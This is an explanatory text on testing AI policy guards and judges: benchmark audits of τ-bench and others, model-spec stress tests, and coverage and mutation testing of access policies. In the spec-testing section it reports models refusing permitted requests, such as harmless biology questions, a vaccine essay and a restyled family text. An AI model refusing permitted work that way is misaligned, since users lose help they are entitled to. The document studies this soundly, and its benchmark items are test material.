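A language model can judge cases that are hard to put into code, such as whether a customer really confirmed a cancellation, and it is cheaper than a person. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for faulty tasks among the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. For each failed run, the judge received the policy, the full record and the answer key, and had to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault.

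| Judge | Tasks flagged | Also faulty according to people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many that the people considered sound. The models' detection rate may be overstated, because the people checked the tasks after the models had produced an initial list. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at telling faulty tasks from sound ones. Measuring how many faults a judge misses is harder than measuring its false alarms, because it requires planting known faults.

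### Cases that the text leaves open

Sometimes the sources disagree because the policy doesn't settle the case. In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that every general rule has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose, and asked whether the park rule would stop local patriots from putting up a working army truck as a war memorial.

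Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida have since put such questions to the public, and reported in 2020 that people's verdicts depended on both a rule's wording and its purpose. Wording mattered more overall, but purpose had more influence when people judged spontaneously than when they reflected. Also in 2020, Kevin Tobia published experiments in which people who consulted a dictionary definition tended to count more things as vehicles than people who looked at examples of the word in use. If readers split over roller skates for reasons like these, adding more raters will show which reading is more popular but not which one the park's owner intended.

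The airline policy is also ambiguous. "Within 24 hours of booking" doesn't settle whether a customer can cancel at exactly 24 hours. The formula in this reference uses "at most 24 hours", so the customer still can. If the booking system records times to the minute, "exactly 24 hours" lasts a whole minute, and some customers will call during it. More often, a customer will ask to cancel 23 hours and 55 minutes after booking and confirm ten minutes later, and the policy doesn't specify which time counts.

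It is usually best to ask the owner and record the ruling next to the test, with the date and the name of the person who made it. The ruling should also go into the policy text, because otherwise the test penalises a system for not following a decision that nobody gave it. Xiao and Cai found a case of this kind in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. The expected answer to a tax question was correct under the full statute, but the excerpt shown to the model left out the tax rates.

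If no ruling is available, the tester can make "undetermined" the expected verdict, which suits a system that can ask for help. The airline's agent would pass by transferring the customer to a colleague, and would fail by cancelling or refusing on its own authority. But a guard that can only answer allow or forbid would always fail this test. For such a guard, the scenario can stay in the suite as an unscored reminder. The tester should decide which cases to exclude before running the tests, because it is tempting afterwards to discard those that a favoured system got wrong. Anyone who publishes the score should report the number of cases before and after exclusions.

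A simple search can find some open cases. If two tests give a system exactly the same information but expect opposite verdicts, either one verdict is wrong or a deciding fact is missing. Xiao and Cai ran this search on PolicyGuardBench, where the task is to say whether a summary of an agent's actions shows a policy violation, and found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. The test portion of the benchmark's stricter release had 60 such groups, containing 143 of the 11,545 records. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least 61 of those 143 wrong. The conflict alone does not show which label to change, since the summaries may have left out a detail that distinguished the cases.

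### Principles that conflict

Two clear rules in a long policy can also conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had observed in the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models. For each pair, language models wrote a user request that forces a choice between the two values. For "task adherence" and "business optimization", for example, a user who is about to address a company board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The language models also wrote two slanted versions of each request, in which the user already favours one of the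 values.

This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and the analysis focuses on a varied subset of 300,000. Twelve models from four companies answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each value in the pair. Disagreement is measured by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value divides the models more. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of them did in over 70,000. These figures are weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary use, because every scenario was designed to provoke a conflict.

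To connect the disagreement to OpenAI's published specification, Zhang and colleagues had three models grade the answers of five OpenAI models against it. The table gives the graders' majority verdict, where "fail" includes answers whose compliance they found ambiguous.

| | Random scenarios | Scenarios that divide OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| All five models comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
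| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most because if five models give very different answers and all of them fail, perhaps no answer could have complied. Zhang and colleagues found requests for information that could support legitimate research but could also cause harm. Granting these requests broke the safety rules, while refusing them broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

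Disagreement between models helps locate where a specification may be faulty, but it's weak evidence that any particular passage is. Even among the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models, at least one model complied in about 95 per cent. Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the specification. Claude 4 Opus, for example, refused harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because of a safety filter attached to Opus. Some rules also deliberately allow more than one response. When a user in a dangerous area wanted to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, some with safety advice and some without, and the graders accepted every answer.

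Agreement among models does not show that a specification is clear or that the models follow it. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because the specification says that no topic is off limits. But the specification also calls for factual accuracy, which a reader could use to defend the refusal.

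Grading the answers was also difficult. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48 per cent as violations, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37 per cent and o3 36 per cent. Any two of them agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of the answers, and the overall agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a user asked the model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in youth slang, and the model declined. Gemini labelled the refusal acceptable pushback, while Claude labelled it a violation because the specification lets users have their own texts transformed.

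Such splits have a large effect on the results. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 per cent of the time if one grader's objection was enough. Somebody testing a company policy could use these splits to choose which questions to take to the policy's owner.

### Wrong verdicts in published benchmarks

τ-bench, the source of the airline policy, shows how much faulty verdicts can distort. Each task describes a customer's request, and its author supplies the actions that a correct agent should take. When Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks, they found faults in half of them.

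| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected actions break the policy | 9 | The agent should cancel although the customer's reason is neither health nor weather |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer doesn't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The reservation to cancel lies in the past |

Five of the nine tasks in the first row expect a cancellation that the policy forbids. These are forbid tests mislabeled as allow tests, so an agent can pass them only by breaking the policy.

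Kirgis and colleagues then recalculated the scores of 13 agents, using the share of tasks that an agent would complete in all of five attempts. When they left out the faulty tasks, the average rose from 20.8 per cent (about 10.4 of 50 tasks) to 40.0 per cent (10 of 25). So the average agent reliably completed ten of the sound tasks and almost none of the faulty ones.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon had already reviewed the same benchmark in *SABER* (2025). They found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" when there are two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them. They also found wrong answers. In one airline task, the expected action is to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy requires the reservation to be changed or canceled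 first and the customer wants neither. They corrected the answers, added the missing details to the instructions and ran three models again.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. Part of the increase may come from the clearer instructions, which make a task easier as well as fairer, rather than from correcting mistaken verdicts. Scores in the retail section rose by 3 to 9 points. The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, had the same faults because it at first kept the airline and retail tasks unchanged. Sierra, the company that made both benchmarks, later used this audit to help correct tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, the τ-bench page of a university leaderboard for agents, ranks systems on 26 airline tasks and leaves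 out the other 24 because of known faults.

The two audits agree on 41 of the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues flagged five tasks that the Amazon group did not, and the Amazon group flagged four that Kirgis and colleagues did not. So even careful people with the policy in front of them disagreed on almost one task in five.

There may also be errors that neither group noticed. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and their model judges looked only at failed runs. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct behaviour, but it tends to miss tests that accept bad behaviour, because those rarely produce a suspicious failure. Xiao and Cai found such tests by deliberately feeding wrong answers to the graders. In WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks, one task requires gaps of at most an hour between scheduled requests. Its checker accepted a schedule with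 a two-hour gap because its limit for that task was 24 hours. In a task from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a workplace, an agent must tell managers the cost of some equipment and whether their budgets cover it. Replies with the right totals got full credit even when they gave the wrong answer about the budgets.

If correcting an error changes only the expected answer or the scoring, the stored responses can be scored again. Xiao and Cai did this for the tax amounts in LegalBench, where the scorer deleted decimal points and so read $259,487.13 as almost 26 million dollars. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. After they fixed both faults, the number of accepted answers out of 96 rose from 8 or 9 to between 87 and 91 for each of three models. If the correction changes the policy text or the facts of a case, the systems have to run again, because the old responses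 answered a different question. That includes the 24-hour ruling, once the airline has added it to the policy.

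## Generating cases from the structure of the rules

People who write scenarios by hand test only the situations they think of. If the rules are machine-readable, a program can find situations that exercise each rule, but someone still has to supply the expected verdicts.

Researchers developed most of these methods for access-control policies, especially those written in XACML, the language used in the Nottingham example. An XACML rule has an effect (permit or deny) and conditions that determine which requests it applies to. A policy is a list of rules with a *combining algorithm*, which decides the result when several rules apply. Under "deny-overrides", one deny outweighs any number of permits. "Permit-overrides" does the opposite, and under "first-applicable" the first rule that applies decides. *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and Shen, 2018) uses a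 small shop policy as its example. The policy denies liquor and medicine to customers in the "blue" group, denies them more than ten drinks, and permits everything else.

The airline policy becomes five rules under first-applicable. Rule 1 deals with customers who have not confirmed, so the later rules don't need to mention confirmation. Four digits describe a case, one each for C, H, A and I, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, 1100 describes a customer who has confirmed and booked within the past 24 hours, but whose flight is running and whose insurance does not cover the cancellation.

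| Rule | Condition | Effect | Cases that the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not C | forbid | all eight that begin with 0 |
| 2 | H | allow | 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 |
| 3 | A | allow | 1010, 1011 |
| 4 | I | allow | 1001 |
| 5 | none | forbid | 1000 |

### One case for each rule

A test suite has *rule coverage* if, for every rule, at least one case makes that rule take effect. The case has to satisfy the rule's condition without being decided by an earlier rule. In 1101, insurance covers the cancellation, but rule 2 allows it first, so only 1001 tests rule 4.

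In a long policy, nobody can find such cases by reading a table. Xu and colleagues therefore use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. For each rule, their tool collects three requirements: the request falls under the policy, no earlier rule has settled the verdict, and the rule's own condition holds. All earlier rules matter under the first-applicable combining algorithm, but only earlier deny rules matter under deny-overrides. To test the shop's limit on drinks, the solver must find a blue customer who orders more than ten drinks but no liquor or medicine. It might return an order for 11 drinks, which the tool turns into an access request. If no values can meet the requirements, the rule can never take effect, which is probably useful for its author to know.

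For the airline, a tester can take one case from each row of the table, such as 0000, 1100, 1010, 1001 and 1000. But all five tests still pass if somebody deletes rule 1, which requires the agent to get confirmation, because case 0000 then falls through to rule 5, which forbids the cancellation because there is no ground for it.

### Decisions and conditions

*Decision coverage* requires each rule's condition to be true in one case and false in another. The five airline cases meet this requirement but still miss the deleted rule.

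Xu and colleagues add a third outcome, an error, which occurs when a request lacks a value that the rule needs. For the airline, this could be a booking record with no booking time. Incomplete requests can reveal faults that complete requests cannot. In one of their examples, a policy denies access to men named Tom and to anyone named Lee in the class CS221, and permits everyone else. Its author used the deny-overrides algorithm instead of the correct one, permit-unless-deny. The two algorithms give the same verdict on every complete request, but if a request from Lee omits the class, deny-overrides returns "indeterminate" and permit-unless-deny grants access.

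*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, comes from the rules for certifying aircraft software. In MC/DC, an expression such as "C and (H or A or I)" is a decision, and C, H, A and I are its conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own, so each condition must be true in one case and false in another.

To show that H matters in the airline formula, the tester sets C to yes and A and I to no, because otherwise H doesn't affect the verdict. The two cases are then 1100 and 1000. By the same reasoning, the pair for A is 1010 and 1000, and the pair for I is 1001 and 1000. To show that C matters, the tester can change C in any case with at least one ground. Using 1100, which is already in the set, adds only 0100, for a total of five cases.

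| Case | Verdict | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | allow | |
| 0100 | forbid | C matters (compare 1100) |
| 1000 | forbid | H matters (compare 1100) |
| 1010 | allow | A matters (compare 1000) |
| 1001 | allow | I matters (compare 1000) |

The five cases form minimal pairs and match the first five of the six tests written by hand from the policy text. The sixth test has no counterpart because the formula merges the two facts about insurance. The number of cases grows slowly with the number of conditions. If a rule joins n conditions using only "and" or only "or", n + 1 cases are enough, so a rule with ten alternative grounds needs 11 cases rather than all 1,024 combinations.

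The MC/DC suite differs from the earlier one only in having 0100 instead of 0000, but that case exposes the deletion of rule 1. The customer in 0100 has a ground for cancelling, so without rule 1 the policy allows the cancellation.

However, the suite includes 0100 only because the tester treated the whole policy as one formula. Xu and colleagues apply MC/DC separately to the conditions of each rule. In the five-rule version of the airline policy, each rule has at most one condition, so MC/DC requires only decision coverage, which the suite with 0000 achieves. The same policy can therefore need different tests depending on how its author arranged the rules. For a short policy, it is worth joining the rules into one formula before generating the cases.

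### Pairs of rules that could conflict

Another way to find 0100 is to look for cases where two rules apply at once. *Rule pair coverage* requires such a case for every pair of rules that can apply together, except pairs that include a default rule, such as the airline's rule 5. A narrower version covers only pairs with opposite effects, since two rules that both allow an action cannot contradict each other.

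In the airline policy, rule 1, the confirmation rule, conflicts with rule 2 in case 0100, with rule 3 in 0010 and with rule 4 in 0001. The expected verdict in all three cases is forbid. If somebody moves rule 1 below rule 2, case 0100 will be allowed and the test will fail. Case 0111 alone satisfies the criterion for all three pairs, but if it failed, the tester couldn't tell which rule had moved above rule 1.

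Many policies have few or no overlaps. In the shop policy, one order cannot be for both liquor and drinks, so no request triggers both deny rules. One of the larger policies that Xu and colleagues tested, itrust, has 64 mutually exclusive rules, and the method produced no cases for it.

### Combining values two at a time

Cases can also come from the facts alone. *Pairwise testing* picks a small set of cases in which, for any two facts, every combination of their values appears at least once. The airline policy has six pairs of facts with four combinations each, so the cases must cover 24 combinations.

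Case 0000 covers the six combinations in which both facts are "no". Each of the other four cases has exactly one "no", in a different position, so together they cover every combination of one "yes" and one "no" and every combination of two "yes" values.

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0000 | forbid |
| 0111 | forbid |
| 1011 | allow |
| 1101 | allow |
| 1110 | allow |

Three yes-or-no facts need only four cases, but four facts need five. Such a table is called a *covering array*, and it can also cover combinations of three or more values. The research centre SBA Research (2019) gives the example of ten settings that are each on or off. There are 120 ways to choose three settings and eight combinations for each choice, or 960 combinations in total. Each test covers 120 of these, and 13 tests cover them all, whereas testing every combination of all ten settings would take 1,024 tests.

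*Access Control Policy Tool ACPT*, a presentation of a tool for checking access rules, states that the failures in real-world reports involved at most six interacting conditions. This is why testing stops at small combinations. Covering combinations of six is cautious, though covering only pairs takes less work.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of cases much less when there are few facts with many possible values. In *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies* (2008), Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon tried it on policies for a library, a hospital, an auction site and a meeting system. Each request combines a role, a permission and a context, such as a borrower returning a book on a maintenance day. The library has 7 roles, 10 permissions and 4 contexts, or 280 combinations. A pairwise suite must match every role with every permission, so it needs at least 70 cases, and their tool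 produced 70. Across the four systems, the pairwise suites had 70 to 184 cases, compared with 280 to 736 for all combinations. Generating them took less than a second.

Pretschner and colleagues also used the rules to choose the combinations. For each rule, the tool picks roles that either match the rule or don't, and does the same for permissions and contexts. When all three match, the tool produces one case per rule in all four systems. When one or more don't match, the cases fall just outside the rule or far from it, depending on how many.

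A combination needs setup before it can run as a test. To test a student returning a book on a maintenance day, the test code first has to log in the student, create a book, lend it to the student and set the date. Pretschner and colleagues left this step to people. Some combinations are also impossible. If a tester splits the airline's insurance fact into two (the customer bought insurance, and it covers the reason), the generator has to exclude cases where the insurance covers the reason but the customer bought none.

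### Separate suites for allow and forbid

In the pairwise suite for the airline, every confirmed customer has two grounds for cancelling, so if the policy fails to recognise one, the other can hide the mistake. Kuhn, Hu and colleagues avoid this in *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing* by generating the allow tests and the forbid tests separately.

Their method first rewrites the rules as a list of alternatives, each enough to allow the action. For the airline, the alternatives are "C and H", "C and A" and "C and I". Each one gets an allow test in which the others are false, which gives 1100, 1010 and 1001. The forbid tests form a covering array made only of forbidden cases. Its strength equals the number of facts in the longest alternative, which is two here, so any two values that can occur together in a forbidden case appear together in at least one test.

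For the airline, four forbid tests are enough: 1000, 0011, 0101 and 0110. The suite must include 1000 because no other forbidden case has a confirmed customer. The other three cover the remaining pairs of values. Together, the four tests expose any added permission that depends on one or two facts and allows a forbidden case. For example, the six tests written by hand missed a policy that doesn't require confirmation for insurance but does for the other two grounds. The new tests expose it because it wrongly allows 0011 and 0101.

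Kuhn, Yaga and colleagues (2018) call this approach "pseudo-exhaustive" because it tests every combination of the values that a decision depends on and ignores the rest. Testers don't have to work out the expected verdict for each case, since one suite should produce only permissions and the other only refusals. However, the tests can only check the software that implements the rules, not the rules themselves.

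The number of forbid tests can become very large. Kuhn, Hu and colleagues calculate that 20 rules over 50 yes-or-no facts, with four alternatives per rule and up to three facts in each alternative, need 80 allow tests and 720 forbid tests. If each fact has six possible values instead of two, the number of forbid tests rises to 20,820. If each alternative can also contain up to four facts, it rises to 187,860.

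### Values at and beside a threshold

The yes-or-no fact H hides a number, the hours since booking. A generator that only needs H to be true once and false once might choose two hours and three weeks. Both tests would pass even if a developer had typed 42 hours instead of 24. *Boundary testing* therefore uses values at the threshold and just beside it. If the booking system records times to the minute, the airline needs these three cases:

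| Time since booking | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 23 hours 59 minutes | allow |
| 24 hours | allow |
| 24 hours 1 minute | forbid |

The last case exposes the typo, and the middle one exposes the mistake of writing "less than 24 hours" instead of "at most 24 hours". In all three, the customer must have confirmed and have no other ground for cancelling, or the time won't affect the verdict. For the shop's limit on drinks, the equivalent orders are for 9, 10 and 11 drinks.

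None of the coverage criteria above requires such values. MC/DC only requires the comparison to be true in one case and false in another, so a solver can return any numbers that achieve this. The tester can add the exact values to the solver's constraints.

The same idea works for the number of items in a request. *Systematic XACML request generation for testing purposes* (Bertolino, Lonetti and Marchetti, 2010) describes a tool that varies the structure of requests, for example by describing the resource with one or two attributes. It uses the smallest and largest numbers of each element, which gives up to 236,196 structures. The user decides how many to generate, and the tool selects them by pairwise testing. It then fills them with values from the policy and some random ones. In experiments on four small policies, the suites had 9 to 35 requests.

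### Comparing two versions of a policy

*Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis* (Martin and Xie, 2007) describes Cirg (spelled "Crig" in Shen's survey), a tool that generates requests using an existing program called Margrave. Margrave lists the requests for which two versions of a policy produce different decisions. Administrators normally use such a program to check the effects of an edit. Martin and Xie instead create two artificial versions that differ only in the rule they want to test, so that the requests Margrave lists exercise that rule.

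They do this in two ways. In the one that takes less computation, Cirg compares a policy containing only the rule with an empty policy that always gives the opposite verdict. For the airline's rule 4, this means comparing "allow if insurance covers the cancellation" with "forbid everything". The two policies give different verdicts on all eight cases in which I is yes. But in the real policy, an earlier rule decides seven of these cases, so they never reach rule 4.

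The method that takes more computation compares the full policy with a copy that reverses the rule's effect. If rule 4 forbids instead of allowing, only the verdict on 1001 changes, so 1001 is the case that tests rule 4. Martin and Xie tried both methods on five policies.

| Policy | Rules | Requests from single rules | Rules exercised | Requests from reversed rules | Rules exercised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
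| conference | 15 | 43 | 100% | 21 | 100% |
| default-2 | 13 | 36 | 100% | 64 | 100% |
| mod-fedora | 12 | 31 | 100% | 110 | 100% |
| continue-a | 298 | 1,456 | 69% | did not finish | |
| pluto | 21 | 170 | 5% | did not finish | |

On pluto, the policy of a digital physics library, the faster method generated 170 requests that exercised only one of the 21 rules. Martin and Xie blame this on the method ignoring how rules interact. The slower method takes interactions into account but didn't finish in a reasonable time on the two hardest policies. Pluto has few rules, so the number of rules is a poor guide to how long the method takes. Martin and Xie consider the number of attributes and constraints a better guide. Fifty random requests did worse than the faster method on both continue-a and pluto, exercising 5 per cent of the rules in continue-a and none in pluto.

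### The size of the suites and the cost of making them

Solver-based generation copes better with large policies. Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020), in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies*, report the number of cases and the generation times on a laptop for 13 policies, including these six:

| Policy | Rules | Cases for rule coverage | Cases for decision coverage | Cases for MC/DC | Time for MC/DC |
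|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kmarket-blue (the shop) | 4 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 0.3 s |
| fedora | 12 | 12 | 25 | 30 | 0.9 s |
| itrust | 64 | 64 | 66 | 197 | 8.4 s |
| fedora4 | 612 | 612 | 625 | 650 | 40 s |
| itrust10 | 640 | 640 | 642 | 1,965 | 211 s |
| itrust20 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,282 | 3,929 | 696 s |

The size of a test suite depends as much on the structure of the rules as on their number. Fedora4 and itrust10 have almost the same number of rules, but itrust10 needs three times as many MC/DC cases. In the itrust policies, decision coverage adds only two cases to rule coverage, one for a request that matches no rule and one for a request that causes an error. No others are needed because the rules exclude one another, so a case that satisfies one rule also makes the conditions of the others false.

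In their 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues described the generation time as roughly proportional to the number of rules, but the 2020 figures don't support this for the largest policies. From itrust10 to itrust20, the number of rules doubles, while the time for MC/DC more than triples and the time for decision coverage rises from 84 to 563 seconds. The slowest of these runs still took less than 12 minutes.

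Deciding the verdicts by hand takes far longer. At one minute each, the 3,929 cases for itrust20 would take more than 65 hours. Rule coverage needs only a third as many cases, but it was by far the weakest of these three criteria at exposing planted faults.

### Prose policies and learned models

All rule-based methods need explicit conditions, a known way of combining the rules and a list of the values that each fact can take. Somebody must first translate a prose policy into this form, so the generated cases cover the translation instead of the original text. Suppose the translator forgets that a customer may cancel when the airline has cancelled the flight. The formula becomes "C and (H or I)", and MC/DC produces four cases, none of which includes a cancelled flight. The policy can pass all four and still refuse every customer whose only ground is the cancelled flight. Only a scenario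 written from the original text would reveal the omission.

Even in conventional software, the rules may not be available in one place. *NIST Special Publication 800-192* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga) notes that an access-control system's policy may be implicit in a mixture of direct restrictions and other access-control models.

A neural network trained as a guard has no separate rules for a solver to reach and no written conditions to make true or false. Pairwise and boundary testing can still produce cases for it, because they use only the facts and their values. If a written version of the policy exists, the tester can generate MC/DC cases from it and run them on the learned model. For a language model, someone has to turn each case into a booking record and a conversation.

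Boundary tests support weaker conclusions about a learned model than about coded rules. A coded comparison that gives the right verdicts at 24 hours and one minute later will normally be right at 5 hours and at 50. A learned model may have no single cut-off, so it could handle the threshold correctly and still refuse a customer who booked five hours ago. MC/DC has a similar weakness. Case 1100 tests a rule that depends only on the four facts, but a language model's verdict may also depend on the customer's tone and wording. The tester should therefore write each case in several different ways and add times well away from the threshold.

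## Measuring whether the tests would catch a wrong policy

When every test passes, either the policy is right or the tests are too weak to show that it is wrong. A tester can measure how weak they are by breaking the policy on purpose and checking whether any test fails. Software engineers call this *mutation testing*, which dates to a 1978 paper by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward. A *mutant* is a copy of the policy with one small fault. The suite's *mutation score* is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

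The score measures how well the tests detect changes to a policy, so it can be computed even if the original policy is wrong. In their 2018 experiments, for example, Xu and colleagues recorded each original policy's answers and used them as the expected verdicts when they tested the mutants.

### Making the mutants

Mutants should resemble mistakes that people really make. These four kinds of fault can all occur in the five-rule version of the airline policy:

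| Fault | Example | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Nobody checks for confirmation | The agent may cancel without asking |
| Changed effect | Rule 5 allows instead of forbidding | Anyone who confirms can cancel |
| Changed combining rule | Permit-overrides replaces first-applicable | The agent may cancel without asking |
| Shifted threshold | "At most 24 hours" becomes "under 24 hours" | A customer at exactly 24 hours can no longer cancel |

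The changed combining rule has the same effect as the dropped condition. Rule 1 still forbids cancelling without confirmation, but under permit-overrides, any rule that allows the cancellation overrides it.

*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) defines 11 kinds of change to XACML policies. Eight imitate typing errors by making part of the policy apply always or never. If someone types "demo5" instead of "demo:5" as a resource name, for example, the rule no longer matches anything. An automatic check against a list of valid names would catch this typo, but not "demo:6" if a resource of that name exists. The other three change the logic by reversing a rule's effect or replacing a combining algorithm. In one of the paper's examples, a policy denies three users an action and then permits everything else. If the combining algorithm is replaced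 with permit-overrides, the last rule always wins and the policy permits every request.

Some changes make no difference. If a tester swaps the airline's rules 2 and 3, every verdict stays the same because both rules allow the cancellation. Similarly, "under 24 hours and 1 minute" means the same as "at most 24 hours" if the booking system records times to the minute. No test can expose these *equivalent mutants*, so the score should leave them out:

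mutation score = exposed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

If a tester makes 20 mutants, of which two are equivalent and 12 fail a test, the score is 12/18, or 67 per cent. Counting the equivalent mutants would lower the score to 60 per cent and make the tests look worse than they are.

### Seven mutants of the airline policy

The previous section gave two suites of five cases each for the formula "C and (H or A or I)", one for MC/DC and one for pairwise testing. The next table shows how they do against seven mutants. The four digits of each case again stand for C, H, A and I.

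| Mutant | Verdicts changed, out of 16 | Exposed by MC/DC cases | Exposed by pairwise cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop C | 7 | 0100 | 0111 |
| Drop H | 1 | 1100 | none |
| Drop A | 1 | 1010 | none |
| Drop I | 1 | 1001 | none |
| Turn "H or A" into "H and A" | 2 | 1100, 1010 | none |
| Allow everything | 9 | 0100, 1000 | 0000, 0111 |
| Change "at most 24" to "under 24" | 0 | none | none |

The MC/DC suite exposes six of the seven mutants (86 per cent) and the pairwise suite exposes two (29 per cent), although the two suites are the same size.

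Dropping C changes the decision only for customers who have a ground for cancelling but have not confirmed. The MC/DC suite includes such a customer (0100), as does the pairwise suite (0111), and the mutant wrongly allows both to cancel.

Dropping H, A or I affects only the customer who has no other ground. The MC/DC suite contains all three of these customers, but the pairwise suite contains none because every customer in its allow tests has two grounds. These mutants therefore pass the pairwise suite.

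If "H or A" becomes "H and A", a customer without insurance needs both a recent booking and a cancelled flight. Cases 1100 and 1010 have only one of these, so the mutant wrongly forbids them. The mutant again passes the pairwise cases, because 1110 has both and the customers in 1101 and 1011 have insurance. A mutant that allows everything is easy to detect because it fails any forbid test.

The last mutant differs from the original only for a confirmed customer who has no other ground and asks at exactly 24 hours. The sixteen combinations don't show this difference because they record only whether H is true. The boundary test at exactly 24 hours exposes the mutant. This doesn't require an extra test, because the tester can use that booking for case 1100, and the five MC/DC cases then expose all seven mutants.

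The pairwise suite still catches a mistake that the MC/DC suite misses. In most programming languages, "and" takes precedence over "or", so a developer who forgets the brackets and writes "C and H or A or I" gets a policy that requires confirmation only under the 24-hour rule. The only MC/DC case without confirmation is 0100, which relies on the 24-hour rule, so all five tests pass. Case 0111 exposes the error because the cancelled flight alone is enough for the mutant to allow the cancellation. With this mutant added to the list, MC/DC catches six of the eight mutants and pairwise testing catches three.

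Mutation testing assumes that people write policies that are nearly right, and that tests which catch small faults also catch larger ones. Xu and colleagues cite experiments on ordinary programs in which mutants resembled real faults closely enough to be useful for evaluating tests. They say only that they believe the same is true of policies.

### How much coverage says about detection

Martin and Xie used mutants to find out whether tests that cover a policy's rules also detect its faults. They made 906 mutants of 11 policies, with 2 to 15 rules each, and compared three sets of requests for each policy. The first was 50 random requests. The second was a small selection from these 50 that covered the same parts of the policy. Their tool Cirg generated the third by reversing the effect of one rule at a time.

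| Requests | Average number per policy | Rules covered | Mutants exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 89% | 47% |
| Selected from the random ones | 3.6 | 89% | 38% |
| Cirg | 5.6 | 99% | 59% |

Tests can't catch a fault in a rule that no request reaches, because the fault can't affect any response. For the conference policy, the random requests reached none of the rules and exposed none of the 82 mutants, while Cirg's 15 requests exposed 79. But reaching the rules is far from enough. On another policy, the random requests reached 12 of the 13 rules and exposed only 31 of 157 mutants.

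The percentage of mutants exposed was nine points lower with the selected requests than with the full random sets, but the selected sets had less than a tenth as many requests. This makes them a good choice when a person has to check every response.

All three scores in the table are probably too low, because Martin and Xie left equivalent mutants in the total. The requests exposed fewer than 11 per cent of the mutants with a changed combining algorithm, and many of the rest may have been equivalent, since the algorithm matters only when rules interact. The program they used to look for equivalent mutants supported only part of XACML. It took about 45 minutes and flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the mutants.

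The 2018 study by Xu and colleagues excluded equivalent mutants and used 14 kinds of fault, including missing rules and rules in the wrong order. These are its mutation scores for some of the policies:

| Policy | Rules | Rule coverage | Decision coverage | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kmarket (three shop policies) | 12 | 63.6% | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| fedora | 12 | 56.4% | 94.7% | 97.9% |
| conf | 15 | 55.1% | 86.9% | 100% |
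| itrust | 64 | 49.9% | 62.9% | 100% |
| itrust20 | 1,280 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that rule coverage is "far from adequate". The rule coverage tests missed every mutant in which a rule's condition was always true. For example, the test for the shop's limit on drinks might be an order for 11 drinks, which the shop should refuse. If somebody deletes the words "more than ten" from the rule, the shop refuses all orders for drinks, and the test still passes. Only an order for ten drinks or fewer would reveal the mistake, and rule coverage doesn't require one.

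The scores also depend heavily on the list of faults. Most earlier studies used only eight of the 14 kinds. Against those eight, the decision-coverage tests for itrust expose 100 per cent of the mutants, but against all 14 the same tests expose 62.9 per cent. A mutation score therefore means little without a list of the faults it covers, and scores from different studies are hard to compare.

MC/DC finds the most faults but needs many more tests. For itrust, each MC/DC test exposed 2.6 mutants on average, compared with 4.9 for decision coverage. Xu and colleagues suggest running the decision-coverage tests first when time is short and using a suite like MC/DC before putting a policy into service.

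### Generating tests from the mutants

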